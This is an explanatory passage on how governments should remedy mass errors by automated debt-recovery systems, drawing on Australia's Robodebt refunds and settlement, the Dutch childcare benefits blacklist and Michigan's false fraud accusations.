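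Next, the agency should use its own records to find everyone affected. Robodebt's records did not show which debts relied on averaging, so staff had to inspect them one by one. They began with people whose recorded earnings were identical every fortnight, a likely sign of averaging. When they widened the search to debts from before the online system and others they had missed, they found more than 97,000 further averaged debts. They had assessed 96% of debts by the end of February 2020, about three months after starting, which is fast for manual work on that scale. Most of this work would have been unnecessary if the agency had recorded, in a single field, how it calculated each debt.

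The agency estimated that its search might have missed between 2,000 and 6,000 averaged debts, and by October 2020 it had found 113 of them. It should therefore also have written to everyone whose debt it had not refunded, so that they could ask for a check. Averaging began before Robodebt, but people with those older debts had to request a review. An agency should not leave people worse off for having appealed, yet some of those who had appealed to the tribunal and lost were still waiting for a refund in April 2021, because the tribunal's decision had confirmed the debt.

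The burden of proof should then move to the agency. All three programmes made people prove their innocence, often with documents several years old. Australia reversed this in its refunds by cancelling debts without asking people to show what they had earned. It initially kept collecting from people who had supposedly agreed with the averaged figures, but some of them may have agreed only that their yearly total was right. Reversing the burden means some people who did owe money will keep it. The agency can accept that loss, or raise a new debt if it has proper evidence.

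People should receive a first payment within months, and accepting it should not stop them from claiming more. Current recipients of Australian benefits were due to get refunds automatically, two to four weeks after a letter in July 2020. Former recipients first had to confirm their bank details, and some did not complete even this small task. Flat compensation for distress and inconvenience could have come with the refunds, but it is arriving about six years later, and up to eleven years after the first debts.

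Serious losses need individual assessment, starting with those of people who are ill, homeless or bereaved. Payments under the Robodebt settlement scheme are delayed further because the compensation fund is fixed. If the claims exceed the fund, everyone's assessed sum has to shrink, so the administrator assesses all the claims before paying any. In June 2026 the court heard that the administrator expected to finish these payments by the end of July 2028, but Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October, gives mid-2028 as the start date. The evidence before the court suggested that the fund could pay nearly all of the assessed claims in full, so paying half of each sum as soon as it was assessed would have carried little risk. A government that pays from its own budget does not need to wait until all the claims are assessed.

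Finally, the agency has to correct records held by others. It should recall debts from private collectors, tell the tax office to stop taking refunds, and ask courts and credit agencies to remove judgments or defaults based on the error. In Australia, 5,833 people were still paying averaged debts by direct debit or similar arrangements in September 2020, because only they or their banks could cancel the payments. The Dutch tax authority kept a fraud blacklist of about 270,000 people and shared some of its information with other agencies, so a parent whose debt had been cleared could still be under suspicion elsewhere. The Dutch government also wrote off many debts that recognised victims owed to public bodies and paid off many of their overdue private debts. In Michigan, some of the accused had already filed for bankruptcy, which a refund could not undo.

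Compensation can also reduce a victim's other benefits if the law treats it as income. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* promised to prevent this, and parliament passed a law on it in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). But recipients must still report changes in their savings, so anyone who banks the money should check whether it affects their payments.
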